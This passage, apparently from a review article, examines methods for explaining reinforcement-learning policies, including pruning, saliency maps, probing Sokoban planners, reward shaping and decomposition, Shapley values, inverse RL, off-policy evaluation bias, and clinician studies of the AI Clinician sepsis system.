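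### Removing and shuffling the agent's inputs

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, tested a sepsis policy without a surrogate. The patients come from ICU-Sepsis, a public simulation that other researchers built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III records, following the AI Clinician's data processing. It has 716 patient states, 25 dose combinations, and a known probability for every move between states. A program called a model checker can therefore calculate exactly what share of simulated patients survives under a given policy. That share is 87.51% for the best possible policy and 63.3% for the worst.

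The agent is a neural network whose 47 inputs are the average clinical values of the patient's cluster. Gross first trained it to copy an optimal policy that the model checker had found. Training then continued on simulated patients, while a safety layer replaced any suboptimal action. The finished policy achieved the maximum survival of 87.51%.

Gross then used two tests to examine what the network relied on. *Pruning* sets all the weights leading from one input to zero, so the network no longer receives that variable. COOL-MC then works out the network's new action in every state and recalculates survival. The other test, *permutation*, records changes in the network's own actions, so it needs no forest and can give a separate ranking for every state.

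The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours mattered most in both tests. Removing this variable reduced survival more than removing any other, and it ranked first in 93.4% of states under permutation. Gross concludes that the network may continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail when past doses are a poor guide to how ill a patient is. The network's survival figure was perfect, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed this risk.

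The AI Clinician's team left a variable similar to the previous fluid dose out of their fluid forests. Gross's result shows that an omitted variable can be the most important one. Because Gross tested a different policy, the result does not show that the AI Clinician relies on past doses to the same extent.

Gross gives good evidence that the network relies heavily on the previous dose, but the explanation that it tends to continue that dose needs another test. The network only ever receives 716 different sets of values, and it has to learn a suitable action for each. A variable that differs greatly between clusters can help the network tell them apart, regardless of how one dose relates to the next. A researcher could test the explanation by raising the previous dose for a simulated patient and seeing whether the recommended dose rises too.

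The ranking may also be specific to this network, because another network could choose the same action as this one in all 716 states and respond quite differently to pruned or shuffled inputs. The size of the change also matters. Pruning a variable has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is a larger change for variables whose values lie further from zero.

Many questions about a policy can be answered without an importance score. COOL-MC calculated that Gross's policy at some point gives 54% of simulated patients the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor, and about 10% the maximum dose of both drugs. COOL-MC could also calculate how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. These answers are exact for the simulation, but Gross warns against using it to draw conclusions about medical practice.

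### Changing an input step by step

Pruning and permutation show how much a variable matters, but not whether a higher value leads to more treatment or less. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* describes a test that shows this direction. It compares two neural networks trained on MIMIC-III. One learned to imitate the doctors and receives their earlier doses as input. The other learned partly from rewards and does not receive earlier doses.

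The researchers set lactate to each of 15 levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above, throughout the 24 hours of data each network receives. They left all other values as recorded and averaged the recommended treatment over the test patients. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate is high. The reward-trained network increased treatment steadily, by about 10% in total. The imitating network reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and by less at the most extreme levels.

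Yet the imitating network predicted doctors' doses much more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. Its low error did not reveal a response that most doctors would consider wrong.

The test has weaknesses. Its measure of treatment combines fluids and vasopressors in one number, so the results do not show which of the two the imitating network reduced. The curves come from one training run per network. The test also raises lactate to five standard deviations above average while keeping everything else the same, a combination hardly any real patient has.

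Another test in the same study deals with the last problem better. The researchers lowered blood pressure, first alone and then while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens when a patient goes into shock. The reward-trained network increased its vasopressor dose more steeply when all three signs worsened. The imitating network's doses hardly differed between the two situations, and on records from MIMIC-IV it gave less vasopressor to the sicker patients.

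The study attributes the imitating network's behaviour to comfort care in the training records and to its use of earlier doses. This is plausible, but changing the inputs cannot confirm it, because the two networks differ in both their training objectives and their inputs, and either difference could be responsible. Retraining the imitating network without patients who received comfort care would be a more direct test.

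### Saliency maps and altered game scenes

Agents that play video games often receive the screen as an image, with thousands of pixels instead of 47 clinical variables. Researchers commonly explain these agents' actions with a *saliency map*, a picture of the screen in which the brightest areas mark what influences the agent's output most. One method blurs a small part of the image, measures how much the output changes and repeats this across the screen. Saulières lists 32 studies that use saliency maps and groups them with methods for explaining single actions.

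*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined the conclusions researchers had drawn from such maps. It found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested several explanations by changing the game itself. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to open a tunnel so that the ball can get behind the wall. Saliency maps often highlight this tunnel, and a popular explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had learned this as a general rule, the maps should highlight a tunnel equally strongly anywhere in the wall. But when the team shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting became stronger in some positions and weaker in others. The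 agent had therefore not learned a general rule about tunnels, though it may still have aimed at tunnels in the usual place.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. The team tried fixing the score, making it count down, resetting it at intervals and replacing it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, often because it died early, while the highlighting stayed almost the same. The map correctly highlighted something the agent used, but didn't show how the agent used it.

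Atrey and colleagues also thought that enemies in Amidar appeared brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference to their brightness. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested with experiments.

Their experiments covered one type of agent and two games, but later work found a similar problem in Pong, a simple form of table tennis. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) shows saliency maps that highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent watches the ball and aims past its opponent. The agent easily won the normal game, but when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, it could no longer return the ball. The agent had apparently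 learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's, because the computer opponent moves up and down with the ball.

Hiding a paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself confuse an agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific change, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The screen looks normal, and only the link between the paddle's movement and the ball's is missing. Agents do worse in this version as well.

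Blüml and colleagues made changes of this kind to many Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and in the altered version the cars never move. More than 120 people played 15 of the games, and their scores rose in 13 of them. Even the most adaptable of the standard agents lost over half of its performance in 10 of the 15. Each agent was a network trained on a single game, so these results can't be generalized to general-purpose AI models. But they do show that an agent can have a high score and a sensible saliency map and still depend on something irrelevant.

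Researchers have since tried to make the maps more reliable. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces VisionMask, which learns to produce a separate map for each possible action. In tests on six environments, its maps were more faithful to the agents than those from five other methods. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how the highlighted areas change during training instead of interpreting individual maps.

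Nobody knows the true reason for a network's action, so nobody can mark a saliency map right or wrong. Maier and colleagues try to address this by applying explanation methods to the Atari console instead of the agent. Their software version of the console reproduces 64 games exactly and allows the calculations that many saliency methods need. Since every step from joystick to screen is known, researchers can check whether a method finds the real cause of a pixel. So far the team has shown only that such checks are feasible. A method that passed them could still fail on a neural network, which works very differently.

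### Changing what happens inside the agent

Changing an input can show that an agent responds to something, but different internal processes can produce the same response. An agent that plans ahead and one that relies on many learned reflexes might both walk around a wall. To tell them apart, researchers have to look for a plan inside the network, alter it and see whether the agent follows the altered plan.

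*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, and nobody programmed it to plan. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board.

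The team first looked for signs of a plan with *probes*, simple classifiers that receive the 32 numbers for a square. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Both were far more accurate than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

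This shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. The next step was to change it. For each possible answer k, such as "from the left" or "never", a probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k. It multiplies them by the 32 stored numbers, g, and adds up the results to get a score for that answer. To push the network towards answer k, the team replaced g with

g′ = g + w_k

In the test levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. Without changing the board, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the agent's stored numbers for squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction to those for the first square of the long route. If the stored numbers were a plan, the agent should now take the long route and still solve the puzzle.

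It did so in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when the team added random numbers of similar size. In other levels, the team tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. This succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random numbers. The lower success rates with boxes suggest that the probes captured the plans for boxes less completely.

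In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban agent with the same kind of network and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each of the network's three layers consists of 32 *channels*, grids with one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that describe future routes. In one of these, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

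When the team erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that gap could have come from erasing more channels, so the team also erased 37 randomly chosen route channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Editing a few channels could also make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 99.7% of cases for channels that hold the next move, but these channels feed almost directly into the output, so editing them is close to overwriting the action. Editing channels that describe how boxes move worked in 86.3% of cases, which is better evidence about planning.

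The most striking test used the team's account of how the network builds a plan, in which certain connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and the team reasoned that stronger connections would help it keep longer routes in memory. After they multiplied the strength of these connections by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. This is only one puzzle, but the success would be hard to explain if their account were badly wrong. The account is still incomplete, since they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

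Input tests alone could not have shown this, because in both studies the researchers kept the board the same and correctly predicted how a change inside the network would alter the agent's behaviour. Sokoban makes such work unusually easy, though, because every square on the board has its own place in the network and a plan is a visible route. Patient records have no such layout, and a network that chooses treatments may not store anything as clear as a route.

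The AI Clinician needs no such investigation, because anyone with the program can follow how it looks up a patient's dose.

### Explaining one dose

Both sides in 2019 agreed that a chart covering all patients does not explain any single dose. Several of the methods above explain a single dose better if a researcher applies them to the individual patient.

If a distilled tree has replaced the agent, the tree's path for a patient fully explains the dose. If the agent still chooses the dose, a doctor first has to check that the tree recommends the same one for this patient. Even then, the path shows only one rule that leads to that dose, and the agent may have used other variables. This doubt remains even when the tree's average fidelity is high, especially for an unusual patient.

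Pruning results averaged over all patients have the same limitation as the AI Clinician's charts. Permutation in a single state is more useful because it shows which variables the recommendation for that kind of patient depends on. A saliency map also describes a single decision, but needs a follow-up experiment before anyone relies on it.

The most direct answer comes from changing the patient's own values until the recommendation changes. Saulières calls the result a counterfactual state. For the AI Clinician, a researcher can calculate it exactly. In the earlier invented example, a patient had very low blood pressure but was slightly closer to centre B, which has no vasopressor, than to centre A, which has one. The recommendation switches to a vasopressor just beyond any of these changes, measured in standard deviations:

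| Change to the patient's values | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| Blood pressure lower by 0.25 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| One laboratory value lower by 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| All five laboratory values lower by 0.1 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

A doctor could learn from this table that small differences in five laboratory values, perhaps no larger than measurement error, decide whether a patient with very low blood pressure gets a vasopressor. That is a good reason to distrust this recommendation, and no importance profile would have revealed it. The same calculation works with 750 centres, though the program would have to compare more distances.

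The table shows why the patient belongs to centre B, but not why the list recommends no vasopressor there. That recommendation depends on what the algorithm inferred from the outcomes of earlier patients. The faulty recommendation that Komorowski found would have passed all of these input tests, because the program correctly looked up a dose based on a misleading record. Finding such a fault requires examining the estimated values behind the choice. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, for example, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) follow individual patients on ventilators and compare the model's estimate for its own choice with its estimate for the physician's.

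## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

The AI Clinician recommends a dose because it has the highest Q, or estimated return, in the patient's state. A surrogate classifier's training labels contain only the recommended dose. If giving a vasopressor has a Q of 71, the label is "yes" whether giving none has a Q of 70 or 10. An importance profile based on these labels therefore can't show how large the advantage is or what outcome produced it.

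### Same actions, different rewards

Two agents can have different rewards and still present a classifier with the same target. Suppose one agent receives +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The other receives +1 for every four-hour period in which lactate is normal, and survival doesn't count. These invented values of Q lead both to the same recommendations:

| Patient's state | Survival agent, Q with and without fluids | Lactate agent, Q with and without fluids | Both recommend |
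|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, low pressure | 20 and −10 | 6 and 3 | fluids |
| High lactate, normal pressure | 50 and 45 | 9 and 7 | fluids |
| Normal lactate, normal pressure | 80 and 85 | 12 and 13 | no fluids |

The two surrogate forests would have identical training data, so with the same settings, only the random seed could make their charts differ. Apart from that chance variation, lactate would be equally important in both charts, although one agent's whole objective is normal lactate, while for the other lactate is only a sign of danger. A decision tree distilled from the agents' actions would also fail to show this difference.

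The difference would matter if the available treatments changed. Suppose a hospital introduced a drug that lowers lactate without improving survival, and both agents trained again with the drug as an option. The lactate agent would learn to recommend it, while the survival agent would have no reason to. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues for studying doctors' goals as well as their actions, because rules that describe actions may not carry over to a hospital with different treatments.

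### Reward shaping

The lactate example depends on chosen numbers, but Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a whole family of different rewards always has the same optimal policies. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the change in potential to the original reward R:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

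As before, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole stay, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, provided that Φ is zero once the stay has ended. The new action values are therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

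For example, let Φ be −5 times the patient's lactate, with no discounting. The agent then gains 5 points for each unit lactate falls and loses 5 for each unit it rises. When the stay ends, Φ returns to zero, which adds 5 times the last lactate value. If lactate goes from 4 to 3 to 2 before the stay ends, the extra rewards are 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. If it rises from 4 to 6 instead, they are −10 + 30 = 20. The optimal policy is therefore the same as for survival alone, even though the reward seems to encourage lower lactate at every step.

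Researchers add such rewards, a practice called reward shaping, to give an agent earlier feedback and speed up learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. If the agent gained 5 points for each fall in lactate but lost nothing for a rise, it could collect points by letting lactate go up and down repeatedly. Riachi and colleagues point out that two research groups added intermediate rewards to sepsis models without following the safe form, although the groups' real measure of success was mortality.

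The theorem also applies to a disagreement in the 2019 dispute. Jeter and colleagues objected that the AI Clinician had no short-term reward for healthy blood pressure, which in their view kept it from learning how doses affect pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival. A shaping reward for blood pressure would not have changed the AI Clinician's doses, except perhaps where two doses were equally good, because policy iteration had already found the optimal policy for its model of patients. The developers would have had to change the objective to change the doses, so the disagreement was about what the objective should be.

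### Splitting the value of an action

The simplest explanation of a choice by its consequences is a list of Q values. It shows how strongly the agent favours its choice, but not what it expects to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful parts and estimate a separate Q for each part. These add up to the total:

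Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sum runs over all parts c of the reward. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the values part by part. In this invented example, an agent chooses between a vasopressor and more fluid:

| Part of the reward | Q with vasopressor | Q with more fluid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 40 | 34 | +6 |
| Healthy blood pressure | 12 | 5 | +7 |
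| Side effects of vasopressors | −9 | −1 | −8 |
| Fluid overload | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | +7 |

The agent prefers the vasopressor by 7 points. Such a table becomes hard to read when it has many parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The only disadvantage is 8 points for side effects. No single advantage exceeds that, but blood pressure and survival together provide 13 points, so the explanation omits fluid overload. It also includes the disadvantages that make each of these advantages necessary. Without survival, blood pressure would provide only 7 points, which the side effects would outweigh. A doctor would therefore read that the agent chose the vasopressor for blood pressure and survival, despite its side effects.

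The separate estimates have to reflect what the agent will actually do next. An earlier method trained each part as if all later actions would serve that part alone. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its estimate for gold was based on collecting gold later and its estimate for treasure was based on still collecting the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the next action with the highest total value. They proved that, when Q is a table, the estimates converge to the correct values for the optimal policy.

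They also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent has to land a rocket. Near the landing pad, shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad determined the agent's choice, and the rewards for landing safely or crashing hardly mattered. By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, if the shaping rewards had the safe form and the estimates were exact, the shaping part of Q would be −Φ(s) for every action and so could not affect the choice. Either the game's shaping rewards did not have the safe form, or the agent's estimates were inaccurate. A chart of which inputs predict the agent's actions would not have revealed this problem.

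*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to agents that learn a policy and its values together. The method would be of little use for the AI Clinician, whose reward has only one part, survival. It suits policies whose rewards combine survival with clinical measurements, such as those for tube feeding and vasopressin.

A doctor may also want to know what the agent predicts will happen to the patient. Saulières counts 16 studies that explain actions by expected future states and 10 that explain them by expected rewards.

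### Shapley values for actions, predictions and performance

Reward decomposition assigns credit to parts of the reward. Shapley values can assign credit to patient variables instead, but researchers first have to decide what the variables are credited for. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) distinguish a variable's contribution to the agent's action, to the agent's prediction of the return, and to the return the agent actually achieves, which they call performance.

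A driving example in their later article, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), separates actions from performance. A car passes two junctions, each with a road sign that shows the direction and distance to its destination. Every move costs 1 point, and arrival earns 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The agent follows the sign's direction if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. The direction then receives these Shapley values:

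| | Contribution to the probability of the chosen turn | Contribution to expected return |
|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second junction | 0.5 | 5 |

The sign determines the turn equally at both junctions, but hiding it doesn't change the expected return at the first junction and lowers it from 9 to 4 at the second. An importance profile for a treatment policy resembles the first column. A long bar for lactate doesn't mean that more patients would die if the policy could not use lactate, because the alternative doses might be equally good.

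Explanations of predictions differ from both. In a grid world where the best move is always north, the agent's row helps predict its return, because some rows are closer to the goal. In one state, the row has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the prediction but zero for performance, since the agent would go north even without knowing its row. Similarly, age could strongly affect a patient's predicted survival without affecting the recommended dose, if older patients did worse under every dose. In noughts and crosses, an agent that always draws predicts the same result in every position, so every square has a value of zero for the prediction. But the opponent's two marks in a row are important for performance, because the agent uses them to decide where to block.

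Performance values can also be negative. In a taxi game, seeing the destination but not the waiting passenger makes the agent more likely to drive to the destination with an empty car.

All of these values depend on what the agent is assumed to do when a variable is hidden. Beechey and colleagues average its actions over the states that match the visible variables, weighted by how often the agent visits them. If two blood pressure readings always agree, this method gives them equal credit, even if the policy uses only one. Replacing hidden values without regard to the visible ones would give the unused reading zero credit, but it would also test the policy on pairs of readings that never occur.

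Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. The public version of the AI Clinician has 47 inputs, which makes 2⁴⁷, or about 141 trillion, sets of variables to consider. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses a sample of them. To explain performance, researchers also have to estimate the return of each altered policy, which is straightforward in a simulator but difficult with hospital records. *BXRL* (2026) suggests replacing the return with any other measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy gives the maximum dose.

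### Inferring doctors' goals

Doctors have no stored Q values to inspect, so researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the doctors' recorded actions. Reward shaping implies that the inferred reward can't be unique. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves exactly how much of the reward remains unknown under three common models of a decision-maker.

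If a decision-maker always chooses the best action, their choices don't show how much better it is than the alternatives. Their choices can show more if they sometimes choose worse actions. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where β measures how consistently the decision-maker picks better actions. If doctors treat 73% of patients in some state, the odds of treatment are about 2.7 to 1, so β times the difference in Q between treating and not treating is about 1. Even then, potential-based shaping of the reward doesn't change the action probabilities, and neither does moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same.

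This extra information is reliable only if the model is right. A treatment rate of 73% could also mean that 73% of doctors always treat such patients and the rest never do, in which case the difference in Q would not describe any doctor's preferences.

In tests by Chang and colleagues, performing almost as well as the expert did not guarantee that a method had found the right goal. They chose a reward, generated 5,000 stays with the best treatment for it in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states, and used several methods to try to recover the reward from the treatments. In one test, two methods produced policies that earned an average of −0.357, compared with −0.356 for the expert, but one inferred reward was 0.345 away from the true reward and the other 0.421. In another test, a linear model earned 0.343, compared with 0.345 for the expert, although its inferred reward for glucose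 sloped in the wrong direction.

They also applied their preferred method to intensive care patients with low blood pressure. It infers what doctors want from each treatment's probable outcomes, and it allows a reward to peak in a healthy middle range. The inferred goals matched several clinical guidelines, while those inferred by a linear model often contradicted them. This is encouraging, but there is no known true reward to compare with, and doctors may follow a guideline for reasons that the records don't contain.

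The method assumes that doctors treat patients nearly optimally and that the records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome. Comfort care violates the second assumption. If a doctor stops vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, the method could infer that the doctor prefers low blood pressure. The first assumption conflicts with the goal of learning a better policy than the doctors'. Riachi and colleagues note that researchers could use only successful stays, but this would leave mostly less severe cases. They still consider inferred rewards a useful starting point for designing a reward.

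Goals that usually go together are especially hard to separate. Riachi and colleagues suggest this is why equal reward weights matched doctors' decisions about as well as inferred weights did in the ventilation study by Yu and colleagues. Taking a patient off the ventilator too early disturbs vital signs and can also lead to more hours on the ventilator, so a policy that avoids one problem tends to avoid the other, whatever the weights.

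### Accurate explanations of wrong estimates

An explanation can report an agent's estimates accurately even when the estimates are wrong. Riachi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag, who built the simulator that Chang's team used, trained a policy on 1,000 simulated stays but hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. One patient had dangerously low glucose and otherwise normal vital signs. The policy recommended stopping treatment, and the learned model predicted a good chance of recovery. A list of Q values would have shown a doctor the agent's real reason for stopping treatment, but that reason was a mistaken estimate.

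The policy performed badly in the simulator, and three off-policy evaluation methods had all overestimated its value. When the algorithm had access to the full patient state, one of these methods, weighted importance sampling, was more accurate, but an estimate based on the learned model was still too high.

Komorowski and colleagues checked the AI Clinician's model by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This match supports the model's predictions for the treatments doctors usually gave. It is much weaker evidence for the predictions about rare treatments, such as the combination of high doses of both drugs, whose value was estimated from a single patient.

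### Why giving no drugs scored so well

The AI Clinician's evaluation also used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to stays in which the recorded treatment resembles the policy's. Both sides in 2019 considered the high score of the "zero-drug" policy misleading, and an invented example shows how such a score can arise:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 800 | 200 |
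| Share that doctors treat | 50% | 100% |
| Survival with drugs | 90% | 40% |
| Survival without drugs | 90% | 10% |

Under the doctors' policy, 80% of all patients survive, which gives a value of 60 on the scale from −100 to +100. If nobody received drugs, 74% would survive, for a value of 48. But the evaluation of this no-drug policy can use only the 400 untreated patients, who all have mild cases. Each gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, to represent one treated patient with a mild case as well as themselves. No untreated patient can represent the severe cases, and because the method divides by the total weight, its estimate covers only mild cases. It therefore estimates 90% survival and a value of 80, which wrongly ranks giving no drugs above the doctors' policy.

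Jeter and colleagues attributed the result to this kind of evaluation combined with a population in which nearly two thirds of patients were relatively healthy. They suspected that the AI Clinician benefited too. When its recommendations differ from what doctors did for a very ill patient, that patient's death counts against the doctors but hardly at all against the AI Clinician.

Komorowski and colleagues denied that their system benefited from the bias in the zero-drug estimate. They argued that such a system would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. They added that the doctors' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI Clinician's is, yet it had the lowest value of the three.

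Their argument shows that the AI Clinician did not score well simply by withholding drugs, but it doesn't rule out the bias. Suppose a policy gives no drugs in mild cases and, in severe cases, a high-dose combination that doctors never used. The severe cases would again drop out of the evaluation, and the estimated value would again be 80, however dangerous the combination was. The AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that doctors had given several times in the same state, but the evaluation compares whole stays, which lasted about 14 periods on average. If doctors had an independent 80% chance of matching the policy in each period, only about 4% of 14-period stays would match throughout.

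Jeter and colleagues also mistakenly described importance sampling as part of the AI Clinician's training, from which it could learn to avoid difficult cases. Policy iteration produced the policies, and importance sampling only evaluated them. The bias could still have influenced the final policy, because the AI Clinician team used these evaluations to choose among the 500 candidates.

Matsson and Johansson later repeated the evaluation with a replica of the AI Clinician. Both the replica and the zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors, the zero-drug policy by an especially large margin. They then used their prototypes, former patients who represent typical cases, to see where the estimates came from. One prototype was a patient whom doctors had treated aggressively, probably for severe sepsis. The zero-drug evaluation left out most patients like this one.

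Two periods into the stay, the replica had a slight estimated advantage over the doctors for patients who resembled prototype 6. But for this prototype, among others, the replica recommended a combination that doctors had never given to similar patients. Matsson and Johansson concluded that the data may not support evaluating the policy for these patients.

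## Whether explanations help clinicians judge a recommendation

The AI Clinician's developers called its treatment decisions clinically interpretable. If that is true, doctors who see an explanation should be better at telling good advice from bad, but only experiments with clinicians can test whether they are.

Such experiments can measure whether clinicians find an explanation sensible (*plausibility*), how far they follow the advice (*reliance*), and whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice (*appropriate reliance*).

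Suppose a system gives good advice for 80 patients and bad advice for 20, and doctors follow 60% of each. If they see a chart of plausible variables and start following 80% of each, they follow 64 good recommendations instead of 48, but also 16 bad ones instead of 12. They rely on the system more without judging its advice any better. With another chart, they might follow 70% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, or 56 + 4 = 60 recommendations. That is the same total as without a chart, although their judgement is much better. Appropriate reliance therefore can't be measured by how plausible a chart looks or by how many recommendations doctors follow in total.

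### A chart for the AI Clinician

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and tested it with 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system, 15 of them senior physicians. Each clinician chose treatments for four real patients from the records while thinking aloud. The team picked moments when the system's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done.

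The clinicians treated their first patient without advice. For the second, they saw the recommendation in words. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of five variables, and for the fourth, a chart that ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had chosen each.

The SHAP chart explained why the patient belonged to one of the 750 states, not why the system recommended a particular dose for that state. The team trained a classifier for each state to predict whether a patient was in it, and used SHAP to explain the classifier's prediction. They also tried other classifiers and importance scores, and found that this type of classifier with SHAP gave simpler and more "clinically sensible" charts. A sensible chart is weaker evidence that the system is sensible if researchers chose the method partly because its charts looked that way.

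Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than in words alone, and reported that the chart did more for their confidence. But they chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time with every kind of display, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. The displays always came in the same order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the system. The study also had only 24 decisions per display, so it could have missed a modest effect on reliance.

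In the recordings, half of the clinicians "negotiated" with the advice, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by delaying the vasopressor for an hour or two. Seven ignored the advice, three either followed it completely or made their own decision, and two always accepted at least part of it.

One clinician asked why low blood urea nitrogen "would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors", and went against the recommendation. The chart explained only why the clustering assigned the patient to a particular state, so it did not contain the answer. The clinician seems to have thought it explained the treatment.

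Nobody knows whether rejecting the advice was a mistake, because the best treatment for these patients is unknown. The study could therefore measure plausibility and reliance, but not appropriate reliance.

### The same doses with and without an explanation

Members of the AI Clinician's own team ran a larger experiment. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. Each doctor saw 16 patients, the first four for practice. Besides the patient's data, doctors saw either nothing, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. The table shows how far the average prescription moved from what doctors chose with the patient's data alone:

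| Additional information | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. This mismatch between ratings and behaviour is a reason to be careful with the favourable ratings in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues.

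The explanation was poor because it listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average of their cluster, and those variables need not have affected which cluster the program chose. If average sodium were the same in all 750 clusters, for example, sodium would top the list for a patient with exactly that level, even though it would add the same amount to the patient's distance from every cluster centre. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. They may have noticed a fault in the ranking method rather than in the recommended doses.

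*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. But greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is better than what the clinicians would have done without it.

### Safe and unsafe advice

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need advice they know is good or bad. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, wrote the recommendations themselves. In a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 physicians each treated six patients with sepsis. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians first chose their own doses, then saw the recommendation and could revise them.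 They also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when it includes cases where they asked for a second opinion. They could clearly tell safe from unsafe advice, at least when the errors were this large.

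Rejecting a recommendation did not always mean being unaffected by it. The team measured influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

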